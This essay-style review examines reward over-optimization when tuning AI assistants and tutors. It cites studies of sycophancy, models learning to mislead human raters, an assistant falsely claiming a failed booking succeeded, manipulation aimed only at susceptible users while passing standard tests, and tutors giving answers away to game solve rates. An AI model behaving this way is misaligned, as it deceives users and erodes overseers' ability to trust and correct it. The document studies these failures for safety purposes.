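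For example, suppose the coach's score is its average session length. Once in 100,000 conversations, the original coach says "leave this window open while I think", and the user leaves it open for a week, or about 10,000 minutes. If tuning makes the coach say this once in 1,000 conversations, the average session lengthens by about ten minutes. The coach has barely changed, with a KL divergence from the original of about 0.004, compared with 0.19 for picking the better of two responses.

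Scores with a fixed range, such as five-star ratings or Brier scores, can't produce errors like this. For the coach, the danger is mainly in uncapped counts of minutes, messages or visits.

By contrast, Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the target, loosening the KL penalty raises the target without limit, provided the target has no upper bound. The open reward models they tested appeared to be light-tailed, so heavy tails probably don't explain the decline that Gao and colleagues saw. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depended on the target.

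Selecting for a high score can fail to find the most beneficial assistant if the score's error depends on the benefit, even when errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of benefit. Suppose the score is exact for very good and very bad versions of the assistant but noisy for middling ones. Under strong selection, nearly all the versions chosen will be middling ones whose scores are far too high, because no error raises the scores of the very good versions.

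A high correlation is therefore only weak evidence that picking the top-scoring version is safe. Picking the top one of the 100 versions was safe even though their scores and benefits had a correlation of only 0.71. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) simulates a recommendation system whose developers underestimate how much users' tastes shift towards what they have already seen. The proxy and the target had a correlation of 0.8 across 100,000 candidate algorithms, but the algorithm with the best proxy score reached only 986 on the target, compared with 56,539 for the best available. The simulation is very simple, but a coach can also change what its users want from it.

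### Whether developers can locate the turning point in advance

Maier and colleagues argue that developers can't know beforehand when tuning will start to do harm. Training never fully achieves its stated objective, because models have limited capacity, data are finite and optimization stops short of the best solution. The objective is also only a proxy for the target, which is everything the developers want, and nobody can write that down in full. Whether strong optimization helps or harms depends on how heavy the tail of the discrepancy between proxy and target is compared with the tail of the target, and developers can't work out either tail for a target they can't write down.

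Maier and colleagues consider harm a "plausible default" for general-purpose AI, because such systems leave so much unconstrained that the discrepancy can grow in many ways. They conclude that developers need a principled limit on optimization, such as stopping early with a safety margin or restricting the model's capacity. They also expect a capable agent past the turning point to resist correction, which could make the mistake irreversible.

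The weakest step in the argument is the inference that nobody can find out about a target because nobody can write it down. A test that users take later, without the assistant, measures their reasoning without a formula for it. Developers can give the test to users of successive versions and see whether the results are still improving. They can't use it to predict the effect of the next round of tuning, and a test with a few hundred users could easily miss an error that occurs in one conversation in 10,000. But it can reveal a broad decline soon after it starts. That is often enough for a reasoning coach, because the developers can restore an earlier version, though it would not be enough for an agent that resisted being restored.

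The results about tails also cover only particular distributions, as Maier and colleagues acknowledge, so they are too narrow to establish the general conclusion. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) study targets and errors that depend on each other. If both follow bell curves and the target varies more than the error, the target keeps rising with the proxy, even though the correlation between target and proxy among the top scorers falls to zero. They also construct a case with heavy-tailed errors in which the largest errors go with the worst outcomes. In that case a lighter tail makes the target fall faster, so the weight of the tail alone doesn't determine whether tuning will do harm.

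How strictly a team can select before it does harm varies enormously. In one case that El-Mhamdi and Hoang analyse, harm appeared only when they selected roughly the top one in four million. Choosing the best of thirty prompts is far less strict than that, though long training might be as strict. In another case, with a bounded target and heavy-tailed errors, they warn against selecting more strictly than the top 14%, even if the correlation between score and target is 0.99.

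Sometimes developers can calculate when to stop tuning. Karwowski and colleagues represent the proxy and the target as directions in a space of possible behaviours. If the angle between them is zero, they rank all policies identically. If developers know how large the angle could be, they can use a stopping rule that provably avoids the decline but gives up some improvement. However, they can only bound the angle if they already know something about the target. The formula from Aouad and colleagues also suggests a stopping point, but only for the gap between a reward model and the preferences it was trained on.

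*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) provides the best support for limiting how much a system is optimized for a score. It studies agents that pursue a fixed proxy defined by outcomes. Under the paper's assumptions, a sufficiently capable agent does worse than one that knows nothing about its environment, unless the proxy contains an impractically large amount of information about the target. The ignorant agent is mostly harmless because it rarely achieves anything, good or bad. The paper also proves that optimizing a suitable proxy by the right amount can produce better results than the ignorant agent does, but the proof doesn't specify that amount.

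Marklund and colleagues' main theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of another. They also consider a version in which similar outcomes share a value, and argue that the problem would remain. That may be true of an agent running an energy grid, one of their examples. It is less convincing for a coach that can only exchange messages about claims, because a question that helps a user reason about tram lines will often help with bus routes. They also note that most known cases of reward hacking have been benign. The case for a fixed limit is therefore much stronger for capable general-purpose agents than for a reasoning coach.

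### When tuning on a proxy is safe enough

Choosing between thirty fixed prompts by their scores is usually safe enough, as long as no single conversation can dominate the score and the developers have read enough transcripts to rule out a prompt that wins by flattering people. Even then, the winning prompt will probably help users less than its score suggests.

Long training on the same score needs more evidence, because it can produce behaviour that no early version showed. The developers should have delayed test results from several stages of training, including a recent one, and those results should be steady or improving. If they know of an easy way to raise the score at users' expense, they should assume that the coach will learn it. A strong correlation in old logs can't replace these checks. If the developers can't run the delayed test, they should stop training while the coach still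 behaves much like versions whose effects they have measured.

Developers also need to be able to undo a mistake. They can restore last month's version of the coach in minutes, but users who have stopped thinking for themselves may take much longer to recover. The longer the harm to users could last, the sooner developers should stop and test.

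## Tuning on ratings and reactions from real people

Much of the evidence on over-optimization comes from small simulated environments or from models that stand in for human raters. But companies also tune assistants on their users' reactions, and Meta and OpenAI have both described the results.

### The case for user feedback

The usual alternative is to pay annotators to compare responses, then train a reward model on their choices. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, point out that annotators' judgements are also proxies, because they follow guidelines that researchers wrote and may not match the priorities of the people who use the assistant. User feedback also costs almost nothing to collect, and it covers whatever people ask about.

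These are good reasons to collect user feedback. Deciding whether to train on it is harder. Meta's experiment is the most detailed published test of such training with real users.

### Meta's experiment with heart reactions

Users of Meta AI can attach a heart to a message. Han and colleagues compared how well hearts, thumbs-up clicks and thumbs-down clicks predicted whether new users would still be active in their second week. When the rate of hearts on a user's first day was 10 percentage points higher, the odds of staying were 8% higher. The same increase in thumbs-up clicks was associated with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down clicks with 7% lower odds. The researchers chose hearts partly for this reason. The link is only a correlation, since people who already like a chatbot will tend both to give hearts and to come back.

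Only about one message in a thousand gets a heart, so the researchers assembled a million examples, a tenth of them with hearts, and trained a reward model to predict whether a response would get one. Across ten versions of the assistant not tuned directly for hearts, the reward model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts in live tests. But the model was poor at telling factual responses from non-factual ones, and it sometimes marked down justified refusals.

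The team then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter model that differed only in the weight on hearts. All three put a weight of 0.7 on a helpfulness reward model and 0.3 on a safety reward model, both based on annotators' judgements.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts in the live test | Helpfulness score | Safety violations on test prompts | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
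| 0 | (baseline) | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

The gains in hearts are relative, so the 28% increase took the rate from about 1.00 to 1.28 hearts per thousand responses. The smaller gain is less certain than the larger one. Han and colleagues randomized users but treat every message as an independent trial, even though one enthusiastic user can leave many hearts.

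Helpfulness fell as the weight on hearts rose. The helpfulness scale has no natural zero, so percentage changes mean little. But if the scores work as they usually do in reward models of this kind, a gap of 0.25 is a modest loss, with annotators preferring the baseline's response about 56% of the time. Safety got slightly worse in both tuned versions, but no worse at the higher weight than at the lower one.

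The most visible change was a more cheerful tone, with more exclamation marks. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The tuned versions also said goodbye more often. People often leave a heart when they finish talking, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart. One response to a user's greeting was that it had been nice chatting. The more heavily tuned version said "bye" turn after turn to someone typing gibberish. Both tuned versions asked roughly half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

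This kind of gaming cuts conversations short. A team that tuned on the number of turns would probably have seen longer conversations instead, with a follow-up question at the end of every message. Developers therefore have to check what tends to come just before the particular signal they reward, rather than assume that gaming an engagement measure always makes an assistant prolong conversations.

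Meta chose to tune for heart reactions partly because they correlated with continued use, but the tuning produced an assistant that kept saying goodbye. Han and colleagues report no retention figures for the tuned versions, so it is unclear whether the correlation still held. For a reasoning coach, the loss of follow-up questions would matter more than the goodbyes, because the coach works mainly by asking questions.

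### Approval without correctness

Hearts mostly reward tone, but an older experiment found that having people judge whether a response is right also has a problem. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tuned two small models on signals meant to imitate human approval. One model answered two-choice questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs. People then checked the outputs of the original and tuned versions without knowing which was which. They had three minutes for an answer or ten for a program, and earned more for a correct verdict.

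Tuning raised approval by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the outputs were hardly more often correct. People also accepted a larger share of the wrong outputs. That share rose from 41% to 65% for answers to the passage questions, with one reward model, and from 30% to 48% for programs.

The tuned question-answering model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. The tuned programming model wrote code that was harder to read but more likely to pass the few simple tests that people had time to write. When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, the models did improve, and they misled people far less when they were wrong. The problem therefore came mainly from rewarding approval, not from reinforcement learning itself.

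These models had about 7 billion parameters and were far weaker than current ones, so the percentages are out of date. But users of a reasoning coach also judge arguments quickly, often on subjects they don't know well. On the passage questions, tuning also led people to accept more wrong answers with complete confidence. A coach tuned this way could therefore make its users' calibration worse while its approval ratings rose.

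### Manipulation aimed at a few users

A trial testing whether tuning leads an assistant to harm vulnerable people would be hard to justify. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) instead used language models to play the users and rate the responses. They started with a small model that had already had safety training, and repeatedly trained it towards responses with very high ratings and away from those with very low ones.

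In one setting, the assistant tried to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Simulated users tended to give bad ratings when they heard about the error. After training, the assistant often claimed that the booking had gone through, or tried to talk the user out of the trip. In another setting, users described a harmful habit they wanted to continue, such as drug use, and rewarded encouragement, so the assistant learned to encourage them.

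The researchers then made only some of the users in the second setting susceptible. Even when 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the assistant learned to identify those users from their messages and give them that encouragement, while it behaved properly with nearly everyone else. The result held even when the assistant was not told outright that these users were gullible.

Harm this selective is easy to miss. If an assistant misbehaves in every conversation with 2% of its users and behaves well with everyone else, a reviewer who reads 50 random transcripts has a 36% chance of seeing nothing wrong. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between the original model and the one trained with 2% susceptible users.

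Paid annotators are harder to exploit in this way. Williams and colleagues explain that a model usually has no information about the annotator who will rate it, so it can only learn tricks that work on annotators in general. A user's messages, by contrast, help the model predict what that user will reward.

Williams and colleagues tried two obvious remedies, with mixed results. They first added ordinary safety examples, which at one point made up three-quarters of the training data. In the setting with harmful habits, this barely reduced the model's encouragement of those habits but improved its scores on the standard tests. A developer who relied on those tests would have thought the problem was getting better.

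They also had an LLM judge discard harmful conversations before training, which often helped. In the booking setting, this filtering stopped the assistant from falsely claiming success, but the assistant then learned to steer users away from booking. The judge caught open encouragement of drug use much more reliably than this kind of steering.

These experiments show what models can learn from tuning when some users reward harmful behaviour, but they don't measure how many real users reward it. Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users to reward it, and they concede that one of their four settings was unrealistic. The models were also small, though the researchers saw the same pattern in several, the largest of which had 27 billion parameters.

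A reasoning coach could target users in a milder way. Suppose a few users give a thumbs-up whenever the coach tells them what to think, while the rest prefer questions. A coach tuned on these ratings could learn to question most users but give conclusions to the few who probably most need practice. Because it would still question most users, its average transcript would look like good teaching.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

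An update to GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew, when GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model, shows how such a change can pass a company's checks. OpenAI's account covers the training and the release. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) adds details from the New York Times's interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

In early 2025, OpenAI's engineers made many candidate versions of the update. The one they released had fresher data, changes to memory, and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The new signal was a reasonable addition because, as OpenAI notes, a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

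The company picked a handful of candidates with the best results on intelligence and safety tests and tried them on some users. According to four employees, users preferred the responses of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

The staff responsible for ChatGPT's tone then tried HH and thought it felt off, too eager to keep conversations going and to validate the user. OpenAI also says that some expert testers had doubts, though they did not explicitly flag sycophancy. The company's release checks included no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between these impressions and good test results, and it chose the test results.

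OpenAI began releasing HH on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Users soon complained of absurd flattery. When one of them mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday the company had decided to withdraw the update, and that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

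The restored version, called GG, dated from late March and was also sycophantic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said so in a post about "the last couple of" updates. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company kept GG because it didn't want to lose gains in mathematics, science and coding. In August, OpenAI made the less validating GPT-5 the default in place of GPT-4o.

In October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the newer, safer version wasn't connecting with users. He linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. The article does not say that OpenAI trained a model on this business goal. But such a goal gives staff a reason to choose the version that people return to most, which in April was HH.

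It is uncertain how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs signal. OpenAI believes that several changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback likely made the shift larger. The Times attributes more of it to the weight given to exchanges that users liked. But GG was sycophantic before the new signal was added, so the thumbs signal can't explain all of the sycophancy.

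The failure of the live test is easier to explain, because OpenAI had trained HH partly on what users liked and then tested whether users liked it. Any taste for flattery that distorted the training would distort the test in the same direction. The testers' unease was weaker evidence in that it came from a few people and included no numbers, but it was more independent of the training signal. A team that tunes a coach on ratings needs at least one check that doesn't depend on users' approval.

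### How an assistant changes the people who rate it

An assistant can also influence its rater's opinions. Suppose the assistant thinks a claim is 80% likely to be true, the user thinks it is 50% likely, and users give higher ratings when the two estimates are close. The assistant can raise its rating through sycophancy, by lowering its own estimate, or through persuasion, by getting the user to raise hers. If the evidence supports neither change, the rating rises but the user's reasoning doesn't improve. A user who has been persuaded will also judge the assistant's later answers by her new opinion.

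Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested the effects of optimizing directly for changed minds. Nearly 77,000 British adults discussed political issues with language models instructed to persuade them. The researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a response would shift someone's opinion. At each turn, it chose the response it predicted would be most persuasive from at least 12 candidates.

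With open models, this selection increased the average shift in opinion by 2.3 points on a 100-point scale. It also cut the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. With commercial models, the gain in persuasion was only about 0.6 points, possibly because their candidate responses were more alike.

The falsehoods seem to have been a by-product. Models were more persuasive when they made more checkable claims, and those that made the most claims tended to get more of them wrong. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Training models to imitate persuasive conversations raised accuracy by 4.9 points but did not make them significantly more persuasive.

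The study also compared two versions of GPT-4o. The one from March 27, 2025 shifted opinions by 3.5 points more than the one from August 2024, but the share of its claims that were accurate was 12.5 percentage points lower. OpenAI also released GG in late March, so the March version may well be the same model. The comparison can't show which part of OpenAI's training caused these differences.

A team that scored its coach by how far users revise their estimates would set up much the same experiment. The coach could raise its score by overwhelming users with claims, some of them false, and users who know little about the subject would be unlikely to notice.

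However, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) found much smaller effects in ordinary use. The researchers built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation on the subject.

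Eight weeks of covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation shifted them by 0.36. In terms of support for a monthly payment of $1,500, the covert argument produced a shift of 1 percentage point, which was not distinguishable from zero, and the open conversation produced a shift of 21 points.

Four in ten people in the covert group never saw the argument because the subject didn't come up. That only partly explains the weak overall effect, since even among those who did see it, the estimated effect was about 0.07 standard deviations. A passing remark in a conversation about something else is much less persuasive than a sustained argument. People in the covert group also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than others did, and were slightly less willing to keep using it.

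This is good evidence against the fear that a chatbot can easily reshape its users' politics unnoticed. It is less reassuring about a reasoning coach, whose users bring a claim to discuss at length. In that respect, coaching is closer to a side experiment in which Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot instructed to present it favourably. Those conversations moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, and an effect of 0.10 remained three weeks later. The researchers changed only the chatbot's instructions, so they did not test what training for persuasion might do.

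They also took the opening messages of some covert conversations, generated openly persuasive replies to them, and scored both the covert and the open replies with a reward model trained on people's preferences. The covert replies scored 0.41 standard deviations higher. This suggests that a coach tuned on ratings is more likely to drift towards agreeing with its users than towards arguing with them, and that persuasion is the bigger worry if developers reward it for changing users' minds.

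### Memory and sycophancy

Many assistants now keep notes about their users between conversations. These notes can make an assistant more sycophantic without any further training. They also give an assistant tuned on feedback more clues about which responses each user will reward.

In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) generated conversations in which a user voiced a plausible mistake, then fed them to three commercial memory systems. They then asked a model a question it would get wrong if it accepted the mistake. They measured how often a model that had answered correctly without context switched to the user's error.

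On moral questions, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 switched 5.7% of the time when it could see the whole earlier conversation. It switched 41.2% of the time with notes from a memory system called Mem0, and 34.3% and 18.1% with the other two systems. On science and medical questions, the rate rose much less, from 1.1% to at most 3.7%.

The notes often recorded what the user believed but left out the assistant's objections. With Mem0, the rate on moral questions was almost the same whether the assistant had supported the mistake or challenged it. It fell from 42.1% to 6.9% when the user had explicitly taken the mistake back. But accurate notes led models to correct many of their own wrong answers. The memory systems made models follow the user, right or wrong.

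For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 American students use a chatbot for two weeks and condensed each student's messages into a memory profile. They then asked five models, with and without a profile, for advice on disputes in which Reddit users had blamed the person asking. With a profile, the share of responses that found no fault with the asker rose by 45 percentage points for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini. It did not change significantly for Meta's Llama 4 Scout or OpenAI's GPT-5.1.

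Part of the effect may not depend on knowing the user. Unrelated conversations of the same length also made Llama 4 Scout and Gemini more agreeable, by 15 and 9 points. GPT-5.1's result shows that a memory profile doesn't always cause sycophancy, but its close successor did badly in Bensal and colleagues' moral test. The difference may be that the notes in that test contained the mistake the question was about, while the students' profiles mostly concerned other things. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases in its own product, but had no evidence of a broad increase.

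The risk for the reasoning coach is in what its notes omit. If they record that a user "believes the tram will open by June" but not that she later lowered her confidence to 65% after looking at past delays, the coach may present the old belief to her as her settled view. Storing the revision and the reason for it would take one more line.

### A high-school tutor tuned for engagement

*Learning to Prompt* (Chang, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which developers tuned a tutor for Dutch high-school students. A small model, the router, chose one of 20 system prompts for each conversation based on the subject and topic. For example, one prompt told the tutor to give warm, step-by-step guidance, and another told it to have the student explain the material. The developers first trained the router on simulated students and then updated it from real conversations.

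An LLM judge marked each transcript for 14 features, such as whether the student answered at least two questions. The students themselves gave no ratings. The researchers weighted each feature by its correlation with experts' marks for 138 sessions. Showing curiosity had a weight of −0.16, so a student who asked why something was true lowered the tutor's score. The negative weight may be an accident of a small sample, or curious students may have wandered off the topic. In either case, the score rewarded the router for choosing prompts that discourage such questions.

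The live test covered 656 conversations with 359 students, and the average score was nearly the same with the router as with the company's standard prompt. Another sensible measure of engagement for a tutor is how often students go on to do practice exercises. They did so after 19.6% of sessions with the standard prompt and 19.1% when the router used the prompt it ranked highest. The rate was 28.1% when the router picked prompts partly at random, but the difference was not statistically significant.

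The study hardly measured learning. Most students did no exercises afterwards, and the only evidence is accuracy on exercises done the same day. In a comparison with a sample size of 56, accuracy was 76% after sessions with above-average scores and 70% after the rest, a difference that could easily be chance. Among the three groups, accuracy was lowest with the partly random router, which sent the most students to practice. It was 64%, against 71% with the standard prompt, but that difference was not significant either, and students chose for themselves whether to practise. The researchers would have had to test all the students, including those who skipped the exercises, to find out whether the tuned tutor taught anyone more.

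## Tuning on simulated users and grading rubrics

The Dutch tutor's developers trained its router on simulated students before real ones used it. A simulated student is a language model instructed to play a learner. Developers can use it to tune on whole conversations without waiting for people, and can score those conversations by a rubric or the student's final answer instead of users' approval. But the score's usefulness then depends on how closely the simulated student behaves like a real one.

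### The training loop

Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, trained a small mathematics tutor this way. Their loop runs as follows:

1. The tutor and the simulated student get a problem that the student model, working alone, solves between 1% and 60% of the time.
2. They discuss it for up to 16 messages. In about half of the conversations, the student begins with an attempt of its own.
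3. The student model then answers the problem several times. The share of correct answers is its solve rate.
4. An LLM judge reads the conversation and decides whether the tutor gave the solution away and whether its help was any good.
5. A formula turns the solve rate and the verdicts into one reward.
6. After eight conversations about the same problem, training makes the tutor's messages from the better ones more likely and those from the worse ones less likely.

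The reward covers the whole conversation, so a poor hint in a successful conversation gets as much credit as a good one.

Developers use simulated students mainly because one pass through the 10,000 training problems takes 80,000 conversations, far more than a team could arrange with real pupils. They can also try eight different hints on the same simulated student at the same point, whereas a real pupil would still remember the first hint when hearing the second. Simulation also lets them test early versions of the tutor without involving children.

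### Raising the solve rate by giving the answer away

The reward in step 5 is

reward = solve rate + (approval − 1) × λ

Approval is 1 if the judge accepts the conversation on every check and 0 otherwise, so λ is the penalty for a rejected conversation. If λ is 0.75, a tutor that states the answer gets a solve rate of 1 but is rejected, so its reward is 0.25. A tutor that asks good questions and brings the student's solve rate to 0.6 gets a reward of 0.6. But on a hard problem, where good questions would bring the solve rate only to 0.1, stating the answer still gets a higher reward.

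A penalty above 1 removes that incentive if the judge detects every giveaway. If the judge misses some, the penalty has to be larger. With a penalty of λ = 1.5, the judge must detect at least two-thirds of giveaways.

The researchers tested each tutor on 500 new problems, with a judge from a different model family to detect giveaways.

| Tutor | Gain in the student's solve rate (percentage points) | Conversations that gave away the solution |
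|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| λ = 1 | 24.7 | 18.4% |
| λ = 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% |
| λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |

Without a penalty, training tripled the rate of giveaways. Tutors with a low penalty also learned the subtler trick of doing nearly all the work and leaving the student a fragment such as "2+3=?". The figures don't rise or fall steadily with λ, so some differences between neighbouring rows are probably due to chance.

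Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between the student's success and good teaching. But the solve rate overstates the student's success, because the student model answers with the whole conversation in view and can copy any solution the tutor has stated. Some of the 36.2 points therefore measure copying, and losing those points may not make a tutor worse. The gain in solve rate in conversations where the tutor doesn't give away the solution would be a better measure.

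Approval alone is not a good reward either, because a tutor can avoid giving anything away by helping very little. When the researchers removed the solve rate from one version of the reward, giveaways fell to 3.4%, but the student gained only 7.6 points, less than with the untrained tutor.

The researchers acknowledge that a delayed test of transfer would measure learning better and that they trained with one student model and no real students.

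### A medical tutor that revealed the diagnosis

The same shortcut appeared in a system with a more elaborate simulation. *ClinTutor-R1* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a tutor for hospital ward rounds, where one teacher guides several trainees towards a diagnosis. Language models play the patient and the trainees, who differ in knowledge and habits.

In early experiments, the reward emphasized whether the group reached the correct diagnosis. The tutor learned to reveal the diagnosis early, which the researchers call the "spoiler shortcut". Rewarding friendliness sometimes led the tutor to soften or skip a correction when a trainee proposed something dangerous.

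He and colleagues replaced these rewards with a rubric that an LLM judge and automatic checks apply to each of the tutor's messages. Some criteria cover structure, including whether the tutor asks the group an open question instead of telling it something. Others cover how well the tutor has analysed each trainee and the group, and the rest cover medical accuracy and safety. No criterion rewards the group for reaching the diagnosis, so the tutor no longer gains by revealing it.

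The reward is normally the sum of the judge's marks on each criterion. But if a message fails on medical accuracy, safety or the required format, the reward is −15, whatever its other marks. Without this veto, a tutor could make up for a dangerous suggestion with an excellent question.

The veto seems to have worked. It applied to 8–12% of messages early in training and to fewer than 2% later. Some of that decline could come from the tutor learning what the judge overlooks, so a comparison with a tutor trained without the veto is more informative. Removing the veto lowered the safety score from 8.3 to 6.9 out of 10 on one set of cases and from 8.5 to 7.2 on another, and hardly changed the teaching scores. The evidence on the spoiler shortcut is weaker, because the researchers don't report how often it happened before or after the change.

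Medical education experts rated the finished tutor above OpenAI's o3, an older general-purpose model, and so did 200 medical students, by 8.6 to 8.4. These ratings, given after short sessions, are evidence that people approve of the teaching, but nobody tested what the students had learned.

### How simulated students flatter a tutor

Simulated users tend to be easier to deal with than real people. In the customer-service tasks of *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), AI agents succeeded 63.6% of the time with real people and up to 77.8% with simulated users, who were more polite and volunteered everything the agent needed to know.

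The problem takes several forms in tutoring, which one subtraction can illustrate. A simulated pupil is supposed to believe that you subtract the smaller digit from the larger one in each column, so it gets 63 for 182 − 125 instead of 57.

**False confusion.** The tutor misdiagnoses the mistake and says, "Check that your columns line up." The columns were fine, but the simulated pupil never really held the mistaken belief, so it replies, "Oh yes, it's 57," and the tutor gets full credit for a useless hint.

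*Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (Do, Sonkar and Sachan, 2026) measured this in seven models. Each model played a student who had given a wrong answer and then received feedback. On arithmetic problems, one small model switched to the right answer 94% of the time when the feedback addressed the real misconception, 93% when it addressed a different one, and 92% when it said only that the answer was wrong. For a larger model, the figures were 91%, 89% and 73%. Training a tutor on the small model would barely reward it for finding out what a pupil had misunderstood.

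The test is somewhat harsh because the researchers gave the models the wrong answer without the misconception behind it. It also has no human comparison, and many real pupils would find a careless mistake after hearing only "try again". Further training made the simulated students much more selective, but a model wrote the training examples to show how a student should respond, and real students may respond differently.

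He and colleagues also planted errors in simulated trainees and found that their tutor got the trainee to admit the error and correct it in the next turn 88.5% of the time. Other tutors did worse, so the tutor's skill mattered. But real trainees might not back down so readily, so the rate for them would probably be lower.

When a simulated pupil shows knowledge it is supposed to lack, a tutor's vague question can look like expert Socratic teaching. For example, the tutor asks, "Is there another way to do it?" and the pupil, who has supposedly never heard of borrowing, answers, "I could take a ten from the 8, and then 12 − 5 is 7."

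Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska (2026), in *Too Smart for Its Own Good?*, studied 130 conversations in which teachers practised on simulated children and the child stepped out of its assigned profile at least once. In the subtraction exercise, two-thirds of these lapses consisted of the child knowing too much. The researchers then recreated some of the cases with the original model. It lapsed again 61.7% of the time when given only the teacher's question, and 70% to 90% of the time when also given the earlier conversation, depending on how they included it. These are not rates for ordinary use, because the researchers picked cases that had already gone wrong, but they suggest that developers who test a simulated student with single questions will underestimate the problem.

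Using a stronger model doesn't clearly solve the problem. Xu and colleagues found that more capable models generally lapsed less, although more reasoning effort did not reliably help. *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (2026) found the opposite trend in models told to answer reading questions like a typical child of 10 or 11. Real children averaged 69%, the models were nearly perfect, and more capable models imitated children less well. The instructions may explain the difference, because a capable model can follow a detailed list of what a child doesn't know but has to guess what a "typical child" doesn't know. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that developers should write such a specification.

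**Shared biases.** If the tutor, simulated pupil and judge run on related models, they may share a bias toward explanations that would confuse a real child. For example, the tutor might say, "Regrouping preserves the value of the minuend." The simulated pupil replies, "That makes sense, so I can exchange one ten for ten ones," and the judge marks the explanation as clear. A real eight-year-old would ask what a minuend is. Using a judge from another model family for the final test, as Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues did, gives some protection. In a study by He and colleagues, two more models re-scored 100 cases, and the study's tutor stayed at or near the top. Neither check would catch a preference that all language models share.

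Simulated students can learn unrealistically fast. Suppose a tutor explains borrowing, borrowing across a zero, and checking by addition in one long message, and the simulated pupil says, "Got it," and solves 503 − 268. Tuning on such exchanges teaches the tutor that one long message is enough. A simulated student with a fixed model remembers the whole lesson while the conversation is in view and none of it once developers remove the conversation. Unless developers add some account of forgetting, the simulated student can't behave like a child who remembers half of the lesson the following week.

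Adak and colleagues add that a simulated student's profile can lead to the tutor getting credit for personalization that does nothing. For example, if the profile includes a preference for pictures, the tutor can say, "Imagine some blocks," and the student may say that it understands.

### Comparing simulated students with real ones

Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, compared simulated students with real ones turn by turn. They had models predict the student's next message in online mathematics lessons between human tutors and middle-school students. For one simulated student, they gave GPT-4.1 a lightly adapted version of the prompt Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues had used.

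When the real student made an error, that simulated student made the same one only 2% of the time. Models trained on real lessons imitated students' language and behaviour much better, but even the best matched the error only 8% of the time. Perfect agreement is impossible because students are partly unpredictable, and nobody knows how high a good score would be. Still, a tutor that practises on these simulated students will see few of the mistakes it is supposed to correct.

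A more realistic simulated user can produce a better assistant. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a small general-purpose assistant, varying only the simulated user. One simulated user was a model instructed to act like a person, and another was the same model after training on what real users had typed to chatbots. They then had 283 people compare the assistants.

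The assistant trained with the role-playing model earned higher rewards in training, but people preferred it to the untrained assistant only 51% of the time, no better than chance. They preferred the one trained with the model of real users 58% of the time. In automated tests, using a larger role-playing model did not improve the assistant, but using a larger model trained on real messages did.

Suh and colleagues also found that the assistants trained on role-playing users did much worse with the other kind of simulated user, whereas the better assistant handled both. Developers can use this check as a warning sign before they recruit anyone. But the study's final measure was what people preferred, which is a doubtful proxy for how well an assistant improves their reasoning.

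### A chess tutor trained on StudentSim

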